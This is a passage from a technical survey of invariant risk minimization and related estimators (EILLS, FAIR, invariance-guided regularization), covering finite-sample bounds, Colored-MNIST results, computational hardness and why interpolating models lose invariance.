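For G = 1, ε = 0.01, 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, the right side is 160,000 × 10.6, or about 1.7 million examples for a squared distance of at most 0.01. Doubling G multiplies the number of examples by 16.

Much of the 1.7 million comes from pairing single examples. Knowing a slope to within a few hundredths is enough to tell whether its square is below 0.01. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the plain average slope gives a requirement proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². With two environments and the same settings, about 26,000 examples in each would ensure that every accepted candidate has a true penalty of at most 0.01.

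A small penalty implies a small distance only if the environments are different enough, which is the weak point of Proposition 5. Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai pointed out an error in the original proof. The current version of *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* acknowledges the error, fixes the proof and reports that the main findings are unchanged.

The repaired proof relies on a strong diversity assumption. As the proof uses it, the assumption requires every candidate farther than √ε from the invariant coefficients to have a penalty above 1. But the penalty is continuous in the coefficients and zero at the invariant ones, so it must be small just outside a small enough radius. For any fixed set of environments, the assumption therefore fails once ε is small enough, so the formula does not describe how the error shrinks as data accumulate.

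The assumption also conflicts with the worked example. If G = 1, no penalty can exceed 1, so the assumption can hold only if every candidate is already within 0.1 of the answer. The figure of 1.7 million therefore illustrates the formula but is not a usable guarantee. A more realistic result would bound the distance by √ε times a factor that grows as the environments become more alike. In the two-bit model, for example, a − b is about 4√ε divided by the gap in β.

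Proposition 5 also requires the candidates to exclude the zero predictor and predictors close to it, which would otherwise pass at any slack. It further requires at least as many environments as inputs. For polynomial models of degree p in n inputs, the required number of environments grows as nᵖ.

### Colored-MNIST with 1,000 to 60,000 examples

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* varies the sample size on four versions of Colored-MNIST, each with two training environments and a test environment where the color cue reverses.

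- *Anti-causal*: the original task, in which the color depends on the noisy label.
- *Confounded*: the color depends on whether the label was flipped. Color alone does not predict the label, but a network can read the digit and reverse its answer when the color indicates a flip.
- *Hybrid*: each image follows the anti-causal rule with probability 0.8 and the confounded rule otherwise.
- *Covariate shift*: the labels have no noise, and the color is random at first. Selective sampling then keeps mostly images whose color matches the label, so the color adds nothing once the digit is known.

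The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in the test environment, averaged over ten trials. In the three versions with label noise, a predictor that ignores color has an error of at least 25%.

| Training examples | Anti-causal: ERM / IRM | Confounded: ERM / IRM | Hybrid: ERM / IRM | Covariate shift: ERM / IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.0 / 77.1 | 65.2 / 65.6 | 65.4 / 67.0 | 47.3 / 42.8 |
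| 5,000 | 75.2 / 74.9 | 67.9 / 67.6 | 62.9 / 61.1 | 23.9 / 28.9 |
| 10,000 | 74.7 / 60.4 | 66.9 / 59.3 | 62.1 / 51.5 | 15.8 / 14.8 |
| 30,000 | 69.9 / 49.6 | 67.3 / 47.0 | 60.5 / 35.0 | 9.9 / 11.2 |
| 60,000 | 72.0 / 32.8 | 67.6 / 44.9 | 59.7 / 32.8 | 8.2 / 9.6 |

Under covariate shift, neither IRM nor ERM is consistently better, as Proposition 4 suggests. In the other three versions, IRM has no clear advantage at 1,000 or 5,000 examples but a large one at 60,000. The confounded version is the hardest. Even with all 60,000 examples, IRM's error is about 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while ERM's is roughly 0.7.

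The 77% error at small samples means that the network still relied on color, since a collapse to the zero predictor would give an error near 50%. One likely reason for this reliance is that a large network can fit a small sample completely, which makes the measured penalty vanish.

Ahuja and co-authors chose the penalty weight using only held-out data from the training environments, which is an advantage over the original Colored-MNIST experiment. But they always trained IRM for 1,000 steps with batches of 512. This means hundreds of passes through 1,000 examples but only about ten through 60,000, so some of the improvement may come from repeating examples less often rather than from having more data. Proposition 5 also doesn't cover these experiments, because it concerns linear or polynomial models with many environments, and the experiments used a neural network with two.

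Simulated regressions with ten inputs and two environments showed a different pattern. In the anti-causal case, IRM's squared distance from the invariant coefficients fell from 0.82 at 50 examples to 0.53 at 1,000 and was still 0.53 at 2,000, compared with 0.77 for ERM. More examples alone might not have helped, because two environments are too few to determine ten coefficients and the largest penalty weight in the search was only 0.1. In the confounded case, IRM's advantage was largest at 50 examples (0.59 against ERM's 1.48) and had disappeared by 2,000, when both distances were 0.07. ERM's bias happened to be small in that case.

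### Guarantees for most new environments

Even unlimited data from each training environment would not show how a predictor behaves in a new one. *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai, 2022) treats this as a separate sampling problem. It assumes that training and future environments are drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. Each environment is a version of one linear causal system, with n input variables, modified by interventions. A *hard intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, and a *soft intervention* changes the weights with which other variables influence it. No intervention changes how the outcome depends on its direct causes.

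A chain of variables, X₁ → X₂ → … → Xₙ → Y, shows why it is unreasonable to require a guarantee for every possible environment. X₁ is always 1. In each environment, every later input is set to 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise copies the variable before it. If any input is set to 0, the chain is broken and Y does not depend on X₁, so X₁ looks like an invariant (though useless) feature. X₁ stops looking invariant only in the environment where every link is intact, which has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With 30 variables, this is about one environment in 540 million. Ruling out X₁ would take on the order of 2ⁿ environments, but a predictor that fails so rarely does little harm.

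Parulekar and colleagues therefore aim for a representation that stays approximately invariant in all but a fraction δ′ of new environments. Their main theorem gives this guarantee with probability 1 − δ after training on the order of

(n⁴ + log(1/δ))/δ′

environments. The theorem is worded as if all the accepted representations succeed in the same new environments. Its proof establishes the guarantee for each accepted representation separately, which is enough for a learner that uses only one.

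The n⁴ comes from treating environments as the examples in an ordinary classification problem. For a fixed final predictor, a representation passes in an environment if the gradient of the loss is short enough, and fails otherwise. The representations here are feature selectors with one adjustable number per variable, and the squared length of the gradient is a fourth-degree polynomial in those n numbers. Passing is therefore a linear inequality in about n⁴ terms, and the number of examples needed to learn a linear inequality grows in proportion to its number of terms. The exponent is probably too high, because only n of those terms can vary freely.

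For ten variables and δ′ = 0.1, n⁴/δ′ is 100,000 environments, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The number is smaller if the interventions affect only k known variables. It is then of order k⁴/δ′ for hard interventions, and of order d⁴ᵏ/δ′ for soft ones if each affected variable has at most d direct causes. Neither number depends on n.

The theorem so far assumes that the true gradients are known. With finite samples, Parulekar and colleagues need about

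(4nG²/ε²)·[log(2nm/δ) + n²·log(1 + 8n^(3/2)/ε)]

examples in each of the m environments, where G now bounds the entries of one example's gradient. Their ε limits the length of the gradient instead of its square, so ε = 0.1 corresponds to a squared slack of 0.01. With n = 10, ε = 0.1, G = 1, δ = 0.05 and m = 100,000, this is about 3.2 million examples per environment.

With that many examples, every measured gradient is within ε of the true one, for all representations at once. A representation passes if its measured gradient has length at most ε, which means its true gradient has length at most 2ε. Every exactly invariant representation passes, because its true gradient is zero. Accepting true gradients of up to 2ε, rather than ε, removes the need for the separation κ. Representations close to the boundary may pass or fail by chance, but any that pass are still within the 2ε limit.

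The published proof of this step has a small gap because it estimates the gradient's length as the square root of a product of two half-sample gradients, and that product can be negative. Using the length of the plain average gradient instead fixes this without changing the order of the bound. This length is biased upward, but the allowed error of ε already covers the bias.

In a simulation with seven variables, far fewer environments were enough. Parulekar and colleagues trained on 3 to 20 random interventions, with 200,000 examples each, and kept the sets of variables whose regression coefficients were nearly the same in all of them. Most of these sets remained stable in most of 100 new environments of the same kind. They were less stable when the new environments came from a different distribution, which reversed the signs of some causal effects. The ERM coefficients were almost never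 stable.

The guarantee covers invariance but not accuracy. A representation that discards every input passes in all environments, and the method does not select the accepted representation with the lowest loss.

### A predictor that slack cannot exclude

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that a tiny penalty can be very weak evidence of invariance when the representation is nonlinear. In their model, the label determines the averages of two groups of normally distributed features. For a given label, the first group's average is the same in every environment, while the average of the second group, which has dₑ features, varies. The learner sees a possibly nonlinear transformation of all the features.

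If the transformation and the representation are both linear, IRM finds the invariant predictor when there are more environments than unstable features (dₑ), apart from degenerate cases. With dₑ or fewer environments, a predictor that uses the unstable features also satisfies the constraint exactly and has a lower loss. In a simulation with six unstable features, IRM performed like ERM until it had about seven environments. More examples per environment cannot make up for too few environments, because the theorem already assumes infinitely many examples.

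No such threshold exists for nonlinear representations. Rosenfeld and co-authors construct a counterexample by drawing a ball around the center of each cluster of training data in the space of unstable features. Their predictor uses only the stable features inside the balls and behaves like ERM elsewhere, using all the features. Nearly all the training data lie inside the balls, so the predictor looks invariant.

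Let r > 1 be a parameter that controls the radius of the balls. When the features have variance 1, the fraction of training data outside them is at most

p = exp(−dₑ·min(r − 1, (r − 1)²)/8),

and the penalty is of order p², times a factor that grows only in proportion to dₑ and the squared size of the cluster centers. For dₑ = 100 and r = 2, p is about 4 in a million. In a test environment whose clusters are far from all the training clusters, almost every point falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the unstable features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, its error rate exceeds 97%.

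The theorem assumes infinite data, but the problem is worse with a finite sample. With 60,000 training examples and p = 4 in a million, the expected number of examples outside the balls is at most about 0.2, so roughly 80% of samples contain none. In those samples, this predictor and the truly invariant one give the same output on every example. Their measured loss and penalty are therefore the same, and no choice of ε or λ can distinguish them.

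The result does not contradict the guarantee of Parulekar and colleagues, which covers only linear feature selectors. A linear selector uses the same variables everywhere, whereas a nonlinear representation can use different features in different regions. The theorem proves that a bad solution exists, not that training will find it, and networks may well be biased toward simpler functions. The slack constraint does not provide a guarantee for neural networks, so any guarantee would have to rely on such a bias. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend their linear theory to the nonlinear case but could not formulate a suitable condition on the environments.

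### Which assumptions data can check

| Result | Main assumptions | Can a practitioner check them? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 2 | Finite set of candidates, bounded loss and slope, κ above zero | The bounds, often. Not κ, which depends on the true penalties |
| Proposition 4 | E[Y \| X] is the same in every environment | In the training environments, given enough data. Not in new ones |
| Proposition 5 | Linear or polynomial model, very diverse environments, no candidates near zero | The number of environments and the candidates. Not the diversity, which depends on how the inputs correlate with unobserved noise |
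| Parulekar and colleagues | Linear causal system, past and future environments drawn at random from one distribution | Only if someone actually samples the environments at random |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Normally distributed features, flexible nonlinear representation | Less important, since a counterexample needs only to be plausible |

Random sampling of environments is the assumption that a study's design can most easily satisfy. A study could choose hospitals at random from a national register, and the guarantee would then apply to other hospitals on that register if the causal assumptions also held. Most datasets instead combine whichever hospitals agreed to take part. Parulekar and colleagues also mention splitting a single dataset into artificial environments by the values of some variables. This easily produces many environments, but the guarantee then applies only to new environments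 made by the same kind of split, not to new hospitals.

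## Regression estimators with finite-sample guarantees

The counterexample of Rosenfeld and colleagues needs a representation that uses different features in different regions of the input. Some statisticians rule this out by allowing the representation only to keep or drop each input variable. This restriction lets them prove how quickly the estimated coefficients approach the invariant ones, whereas most slack-based bounds for IRM limit only the loss and the measured violation.

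### Penalizing only the selected variables

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, assume that the outcome is a linear function of some unknown subset of p input variables, plus noise that averages zero given those variables. The true coefficients β\* are the same in every environment. The other inputs may be correlated with the noise, as an effect of the outcome would be. Their estimator, *EILLS*, minimizes

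Σₑ Eₑ[(Y − β·X)²] + γ·Σⱼ 1{βⱼ ≠ 0}·Σₑ (Eₑ[(Y − β·X)·Xⱼ])²,

with sample averages in place of the expectations. The first term is the pooled squared error. The second term checks, in each environment, whether the residual is still correlated with any variable that the predictor uses. If it is, changing that variable's coefficient would improve the predictor there.

Scalar IRM is a weaker check than EILLS. For a linear predictor, the slope it checks is a sum of these same residual correlations, each multiplied by −βⱼ, so violations in different variables can cancel. EILLS prevents this by squaring each correlation separately.

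An example from Fan and colleagues shows why the penalty must exclude unselected variables. X₁ has variance 0.5, Y is X₁ plus noise of variance 0.5, and X₂ is s·Y plus noise of variance 1, where s depends on the environment. The true coefficients are (1, 0). With these coefficients, the residual is the noise in Y, which is correlated with X₂ because X₂ is an effect of Y, so a penalty on all variables would penalize the true coefficients. The table gives the totals over two environments with s = 1 and s = 2.

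| Predictor | Coefficients | Squared error | Penalty on all variables | Penalty on selected variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | (0.53, 0.32) | 0.53 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Minimizer of the penalty on all variables | (0.64, 0.28) | 0.54 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| True coefficients | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Zero predictor | (0, 0) | 2.00 | 5.50 | 0 |

With the restricted penalty, the population solution is exactly (1, 0) once γ exceeds about 17, whereas IRMv1 only approaches the invariant predictor as λ grows. In EILLS, giving X₂ any nonzero coefficient adds its whole residual correlation to the penalty, which jumps by about 1.25 near the true coefficients.

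Sampling error still sets an upper limit on γ, as it does on λ in IRMv1. With n examples per environment, chance correlation between X₁ and the true predictor's residual adds 0.5γ/n to the objective on average, so the zero predictor has a lower objective than the true coefficients once γ exceeds about 2n. The lower limit of 17 does not depend on n, so the usable range widens as n grows, and γ can stay fixed.

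### When the environments identify the answer

Fan and colleagues call a variable spurious if its average correlation with the noise across environments is nonzero. Their identification condition for EILLS is that, for every set of variables containing a spurious one, the best linear coefficients on that set differ between at least two environments.

Suppose s is 2 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. The regression of Y on X₂ alone then has coefficient 0.4 in both, so X₂ looks as invariant as X₁. The two regressions also have the same pooled error, and no amount of data from these environments can distinguish them. When the variables are normally distributed, any violation of the condition leaves a rival set like X₂, which is why Fan and colleagues call the condition nearly minimal.

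Two environments can be enough to satisfy this condition, regardless of the number of variables, whereas the IRM guarantee for linear models in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* required at least as many environments as inputs.

The condition also determines how large γ must be. The threshold is proportional to the ratio of the squared average bias to the variance of that bias between environments, using the largest such ratio over all sets containing a spurious variable. In the example, it grows roughly as (s₁ + s₂)²/(s₁ − s₂)², which is 9 for effects of 1 and 2 but 441 for effects of 2 and 2.2. In Fan and colleagues' example of cows and camels, a moderate γ is enough if the background matches the animal in 90% of one dataset and 60% of the other, but 90% and 89% would require a much larger γ and more data.

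### Error bounds and variable selection

With m environments of n examples each, the main theorem bounds the distance between the estimated and true coefficients by a constant times

√(p/(nm)) + p/n.

This simple form applies when the inputs are not close to collinear, the true coefficients are not too small, and γ is a moderate constant above its threshold. The first term is the usual error of a linear regression on all nm examples. The second is the error added by estimating the penalty. For 10 variables and two environments of 1,000 examples each, the two terms are 0.071 and 0.01, ignoring constants. The second term dominates only when there are more than n/p environments, and beyond that point adding environments barely reduces the error.

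The squared distance therefore shrinks as 1/n when the number of environments is fixed. The corresponding formula for IRM gives only 1/√n, even under its strong diversity assumption. The improvement comes partly from the proof bounding the difference in penalty noise between a candidate and the true coefficients. The upward bias of the squared averages is similar for predictors close to each other, so much of it cancels in this difference.

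Choosing the right variables can take more data than estimating the coefficients. Let s₊ be the smallest squared true coefficient. Let s₋ be the smallest variance, between environments, of the best coefficients on any set that contains a spurious variable. For constant γ, EILLS keeps every true variable and drops every spurious one with high probability if

n/(p + log m) is much larger than 1/s₊ + (1/√s₋)·max{1, 1/(m√s₋)}.

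When a few environments are nearly alike, the last term is about 1/(m·s₋). Halving the difference between them divides s₋ by four and, if γ can stay the same, quadruples the required sample, as in the two-bit calculation. If the spurious variable's bias remains large while the environments become more alike, γ must grow as 1/s₋, and the same halving can increase the full theorem's sample requirement sixteenfold.

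A spurious variable that is only weakly correlated with the noise is hard to detect, but including it adds little error. The bound on the coefficients covers this case because it holds whether or not EILLS selects the right variables. By contrast, the general IRM bound in the previous section becomes infinite when a candidate's penalty equals the slack.

When there are more variables than examples, Fan and colleagues add a penalty for each selected variable. For a fixed number of environments and constant γ, the estimator finds exactly the true set once n is large compared with s\*·log p/b², where s\* is the number of true variables, p is the number of candidate variables, and b is the smallest true coefficient. Increasing p from 100 to 10,000 only doubles log p.

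Fan and colleagues tested EILLS on simulated data from two environments, with 12 variables, of which three were direct causes and three were spurious. The squared distance between the pooled least squares estimates and the true coefficients stayed near 4 at every sample size. EILLS with γ = 20 reduced this distance to about 0.1 at 200 examples per environment. IRM's estimates stayed close to those of pooled least squares, even though its penalty weight was chosen using the true coefficients. The comparison favors EILLS because the simulated model satisfies the assumptions of EILLS.

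In one run with 300 examples per environment, EILLS kept all three causes and no spurious variables for γ between 15 and 3,000. Above about 4,000, the penalty favored a predictor with only one of the causes. Each additional variable adds its own sampling noise to the penalty.

### An adversarial version for neural networks

The EILLS penalty detects only linear violations. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, extend the idea to nonlinear predictors by adding a second function for each environment, which searches for structure in the residual. Their method, *FAIR*, solves

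minimize over g, maximize over the fₑ: Σₑ Eₑ[½(Y − g(X))²] + γ·Σₑ Eₑ[(Y − g(X))·fₑ(X) − ½fₑ(X)²],

where each fₑ may use only the variables that g uses.

Let S be the set of variables used by g, and let d be the difference between Eₑ[Y | X_S] and g(X) at some value of those variables. At that value, the inner maximization is over d·fₑ − ½fₑ², which has its maximum, ½d², at fₑ = d. The penalty is therefore half the average squared distance between g and the environment's conditional mean, so it tests full invariance instead of the weaker scalar condition.

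With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 and 0.25, scalar IRM chose a non-invariant predictor on exact distributions. In the population, FAIR instead selects the invariant predictor, 0.8·X₁, for any γ above about 50. The choice of γ still needs care, since Gu and colleagues suggest 36 as a large enough value for causal discovery, and at 36 FAIR would still use the color.

FAIR also works well in the three shifted environments that left scalar IRM with only the zero predictor. The smallest possible penalty is 0.036 among predictors that use both bits and 0.0001 among those that use only the digit. FAIR therefore returns 0.499·X₁ for γ between about 9 and 3,700, and collapses to zero only above that range. The digit's rate still has sampling error, but this error is tiny compared with the true variation in the color.

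When both g and the fₑ are neural networks, the error of the estimated function shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, as

n^(−a/(2a + 1)),

where a is the smoothness of the hardest component of the true function divided by that component's number of inputs. This is the best possible rate for ordinary regression when the right variables are known in advance. If the hardest component has two bounded derivatives and three inputs, a is 2/3 and the error shrinks as n^(−2/7). Halving it takes about 11 times as much data, compared with four times in a linear model.

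The rate assumes bounded inputs, an outcome without heavy tails, a fixed number of variables and an identification condition like that of EILLS. The network size must also suit the unknown smoothness. Below some sample size n₀, the bound has an extra term proportional to γ, because FAIR may still use spurious variables. This threshold depends on how different the environments are, and a user cannot calculate it.

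The variables FAIR selects need not all be causes of the outcome. If the training environments leave one of the outcome's effects undisturbed, along with every variable between the two, FAIR will keep that effect because its relation to the outcome is stable in the data. The predictor remains valid in new environments that disturb only the variables already disturbed in training.

Both guarantees also apply only to selecting invariant subsets of named variables, such as blood pressure and age. They do not cover learning invariant features from raw inputs such as pixels, which was the aim that led from ICP to IRM. Gu and colleagues list this restriction among the limits of their framework.

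### Finding an invariant set can be computationally hard

The bounds for EILLS and FAIR apply to the global minimum of the objective. Because the penalty changes abruptly when a variable is added or removed, a search guaranteed to find that minimum has to compare all 2ᵖ subsets of the p variables. This is easy for 12 variables, which have 4,096 subsets, but 25 variables have about 34 million. FAIR uses a smooth approximation to the choice to include or exclude each variable so that gradient methods can train it, but without a proof that they reach the global minimum.

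Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that it is *NP-hard* to decide whether any set of variables has the same non-zero vector of best linear coefficients in two environments, even when the covariances among the inputs and between the inputs and the outcome are known exactly. A fast method that worked in every case would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which would mean that P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

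The proof translates 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a regression problem. The task in 3SAT is to make every clause in a list true at once, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". Of the eight ways to set the three parts of a clause to true or false, seven make it true. Gu and colleagues create one input variable for each of these seven options in each clause, plus one extra variable overall, so 100 clauses become 701 variables.

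In the first environment, the inputs are uncorrelated and every selected variable has coefficient 1. In the second, options that contradict each other are correlated, so selecting both moves their coefficients away from 1. The extra variable forces any invariant set to contain exactly one option per clause. An invariant set therefore exists only if the puzzle has a solution, and finding the set would reveal the solution.

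More data cannot remove this obstacle, because data only help to estimate the covariances, and here the algorithm receives them exactly. Accepting an approximate answer does not help either. For p variables, finding coefficients whose predictions are within a relative squared error of 1/(20p) of an invariant solution would be enough to solve the puzzle. In the worst case, the error of a fast algorithm can therefore stay above a fixed level as n grows. The problem remains hard when at most one non-trivial invariant set exists, and also when each variable is correlated with only a few others.

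These worst-case results use specially constructed covariances and do not show that data from real hospitals would be hard. Additional assumptions can also make the search fast. In *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) assume that environments differ only by random disturbances added to the inputs, and that the true predictor has the same squared error in all of them. Their method minimizes the largest loss plus a penalty on its distance from the average loss. If the disturbances are varied enough, every point where gradient descent can stop is a global minimum that gives the causal coefficients. The equal-error assumption is restrictive, since invariance alone allows the loss to differ between environments.

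### A compromise between pooled and invariant prediction

For cases without such assumptions, Gu and colleagues propose *invariance-guided regularization*, which penalizes each variable according to how unstable it looks in small sets. It minimizes

½·(average squared error) + γ·Σⱼ wⱼ·|βⱼ|.

To find the weight wⱼ, the method measures how much the best linear predictions vary between environments for each set of at most k variables that includes Xⱼ, then takes the smallest result. With 199 variables and k = 2, finding all the weights means fitting 19,900 sets instead of 2¹⁹⁹. Once the weights are known, the remaining problem is convex and easy to solve.

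One example has a cause X₁ and two effects, X₂ and X₃, with X₃ changing more between environments. For k = 1, the weights are 0, 1/6 and 5/12 (the paper prints 1/4 for the last, which does not match its model). As γ increases, the estimator drops X₃ first, then reduces its use of X₂ until only the cause remains at γ = 3.5. Intermediate values of γ keep some of X₂'s predictive power, which is useful if the new environment resembles the training ones.

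For every γ, the population solution also minimizes the worst-case squared error, measured relative to always predicting zero, when the covariance of each Xⱼ with the outcome may differ from its pooled value by up to γ·wⱼ. This holds whether or not any invariant set exists. To recover the true coefficients at large γ, the method needs the identification condition and needs each true variable to belong to some invariant set of at most k variables. A true variable that belongs only to larger invariant sets receives a positive weight and is wrongly penalized.

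Sampling error has a similar effect even when the assumption holds. A true variable should have weight zero, but its estimated weight is typically of order 1/√n, so the penalty shrinks its coefficient too. At a γ large enough to remove the spurious variables, the error bound is of order

√(p·(log n + k·log p)/n).

Unlike the EILLS bound, this does not improve with the number of environments.

A larger weight on the invariance penalty also amplifies estimation error in a recent bound for models that generate counterfactuals, meaning outcomes under treatments that did not take place. In *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*, Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026) bound the excess risk by a sum that includes this weight times a separate rate for the penalty. Better estimates of the treatment model do not reduce that term.

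Gu and colleagues tested their compromise on daily returns of two real-estate stocks, American Tower and Simon Property Group. They used 199 input variables and trained on 90 days from each of two 100-day periods, then recorded the worst R² over four later periods. R² is the share of variation a model explains, and is negative if the model does worse than always predicting zero.

| Method | American Tower | Simon Property Group |
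|---|---|---|
| Invariance-guided regularization | 0.131 | 0.048 |
| PCMCI⁺ (causal discovery for time series) | 0.051 | −0.057 |
| Causal Dantzig (assumes additive disturbances) | −0.150 | −0.006 |
| Anchor regression (guards against limited shifts) | −0.199 | −0.018 |

The new method was the only one with a positive result for both stocks, although it explained little of the variation. The 100 repetitions drew different days from the same two training periods, so they provide little evidence about how the ranking would change in other years.

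In a second test, they trained on daily climate data from 1950 and 2000 and predicted 2020. Their method's squared error was 2.5% to 3.4% lower than that of the next best method, anchor regression, on all four measured quantities. For three of the four, the margin was smaller than the standard deviation across repetitions, and all four margins come from a single test year.

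## Why models that fit their training data perfectly lose invariance

EILLS and FAIR have finite-sample guarantees partly because they only choose among named variables. A large neural network is much more flexible and can often *interpolate*, which means fit every training example correctly. When a model interpolates, its measured invariance penalty is almost no evidence of whether it is invariant.

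### The penalty vanishes along with the loss

Under the square loss, a network that fits every training label has zero slope, and so no IRMv1 penalty, whatever features it uses. Under the logistic loss, the penalty is close to zero once the network has memorized its labels with confidence, because each example adds a term of size yφ/(1 + exp(yφ)) to the average slope. That term is about 0.27 at yφ = 1 and 0.0005 at yφ = 10.

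This also happens when the loss is small but not exactly zero. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the training losses add up to at most δ, the squared slope in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the slope changes when the outputs are rescaled. The bound holds because rescaling the outputs could lower the loss by at least slope²/(2L), and the loss cannot fall below zero.

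The full IRM constraint has the same weakness. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that if the training loss is zero in every environment, no other final predictor can do better in any of them, so the constraint holds automatically. Every such model also minimizes the IRMv1 objective for any λ.

A predictor with zero population loss in every training environment is invariant across those environments by definition. No predictor can achieve this on Colored-MNIST, because a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so zero training loss there is a sign of memorization.

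Lin and colleagues trained networks on Colored-MNIST with ERM and tracked REx's invariance penalty without adding it to the training loss. This penalty measures how much the loss differs between environments. It rose as the networks learned the color, then fell to zero as they memorized the data. At that point, changing the color could still affect the predictions for 60% to 70% of the test images. The penalty reached zero sooner in larger networks and with 10,000 training examples instead of 20,000.

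A linear regression model with more adjustable coefficients than training examples can generally fit every outcome exactly. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, consider inputs made up of invariant, spurious and purely random features. If the spurious and random features outnumber the examples, a model can use them alone to bring the IRMv1 objective to zero. More diverse environments do not prevent this. On Colored-MNIST, IRMv1's test accuracy fell once the hidden layers had more than about 160 units, while ERM's kept rising.

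These results leave open whether a better rule could pick an invariant model from all those that fit the data. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that no rule can do this in some settings.

### Two environments with a core and a spurious direction

In their model, the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the input is a vector of d numbers:

x = y·c + θ·y·s + noise.

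The core signal c is a vector that is the same in every environment. The spurious signal s is a vector perpendicular to c, and its strength θ varies between environments from −1 to 1. The noise is normally distributed with variance σ² in every coordinate. The learner gets N₁ examples from an environment with θ₁ = 1 and N₂ from one with another value θ₂, each marked with its environment. It must return a linear classifier that predicts the sign of u·x.

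For a given label y, the score u·x is normally distributed around y·(u·c + θ·u·s), so the error rate in an environment is

Q((u·c + θ·u·s)/(σ|u|)),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The *robust error* is the highest error rate over all θ between −1 and 1. If u·s is at least as large as u·c, the numerator is zero or negative at θ = −1, and the robust error is at least 1/2, no better than guessing.

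The average label at a given score z is tanh(m·z/(σ²|u|²)), where m = u·c + θ·u·s. Invariance requires this average to be the same in both environments, which happens only if u·s = 0. Wald and colleagues show that several other criteria, including equal losses across environments and equal score distributions for each label, reduce to the same equation.

They also need a definition of interpolation that excludes trivial cases, since any classifier can reach zero training error if it may add a special exception for each mistake. They therefore require a *normalized margin* of γ, meaning that for every training example

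y·(u·x)/|u| > γ·√(σ²d).

The factor √(σ²d) is roughly the length of an input, so γ measures the distance from the decision boundary as a fraction of that length.

### The interpolation theorem

Let N = N₁ + N₂. The theorem applies to any sample sizes above 65, any γ up to 1/(4√N), any target error and any θ₂ above −N₁γ/√(288N₂). For each such choice, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension d > N for which three statements hold, each with probability at least 99%:

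- *Invariance is attainable.* A two-stage algorithm, described below, finds a classifier whose robust error is below the target.
- *Interpolation is attainable.* The plain average of y·x over all the examples separates the training data with a normalized margin above 1/(4√N).
- *Interpolation precludes invariance.* If c and s point in random directions, any classifier that a learning rule produces from the data and that separates them with margin γ has a robust error of at least 1/2.

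In these settings, the core signal itself, u = c, is an invariant classifier that interpolates. When its error rate is below 1/(100N), it classifies all N training examples correctly with probability above 99%, and Wald and colleagues calculate that its margin is not especially small. But the sample contains too little information to distinguish it from other classifiers with similar or larger margins. The random directions matter because a rule that always returned one fixed vector would succeed if c were that vector.

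This failure is stronger than the counterexample of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which training might never reach. Earlier negative results for models with more parameters than examples covered specific learners, such as those that maximize the margin.

### Why a margin forces weight onto the spurious direction

The proof sets σ² = 1/d, so each example's noise vector has length about 1. It makes both signals much shorter, with lengths at most of order 1/√N.

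Its first step shows that only linear combinations of the training examples matter. Any u is the sum of such a combination and a part perpendicular to every example. The data contain no information about the directions of c and s in the remaining d − N dimensions, so the perpendicular part of u can only be a random guess. In high dimensions, a random guess is almost perpendicular to any particular vector. In a million dimensions, the typical cosine between the two is about 0.001.

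We can now write u as a weighted sum of the vectors y·x. Let A be the total weight on environment 1 and B the total weight on environment 2. Ignoring small noise terms,

u·c = |c|²·(A + B) and u·s = |s|²·(A + θ₂B).

To ignore the spurious signal, a classifier needs A + θ₂B = 0. The margin requirement gets in the way. The noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular and the shared signals are weak, so each example gets most of its margin from its own weight. If u has length 1, every weight must be at least about γ, which makes A at least about N₁γ. The squared weights add up to about 1, so B can be at most about √N₂. With θ₂ = 0, the ratio of u·s to u·c is therefore at least about

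(|s|²/|c|²)·N₁γ/(N₁γ + √N₂).

This exceeds 1 if the spurious signal is strong enough relative to the core signal.

In their simulation, Wald and colleagues set N₁ = 800, N₂ = 100 and θ₂ = 0, and made the spurious signal twice as long as the core signal. The table uses these values to illustrate the conflict, applying the formulas above to weighted averages of the examples in the limit of very high dimension.

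| Weight of an environment 2 example relative to environment 1 | Normalized margin | u·s divided by u·c | Wrong more often than right when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 3.6 | θ < −0.28 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 2.5 | θ < −0.41 |
| 24 | 0.004 | 1.0 | never (error reaches 1/2 at θ = −1) |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.3 | never |

The plain average in the first row fits all the training data and can still be accurate on new data from both training environments, because its noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise in new examples. Researchers call this *benign overfitting*. The average loses this accuracy when the spurious signal reverses.

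The classifiers in the lower rows also interpolate, but with smaller margins, and they do better than guessing at every θ. This is consistent with the theorem, in which the margin γ is fixed first and the spurious signal is then made strong enough that every classifier with that margin fails at some θ. For the classifier in the last row to fail, the spurious signal would have to be about 3.7 times as long as the core signal instead of twice as long. For one fixed problem, the theorem rules out only classifiers whose margin is above some threshold.

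### IRMv1 prefers large margins

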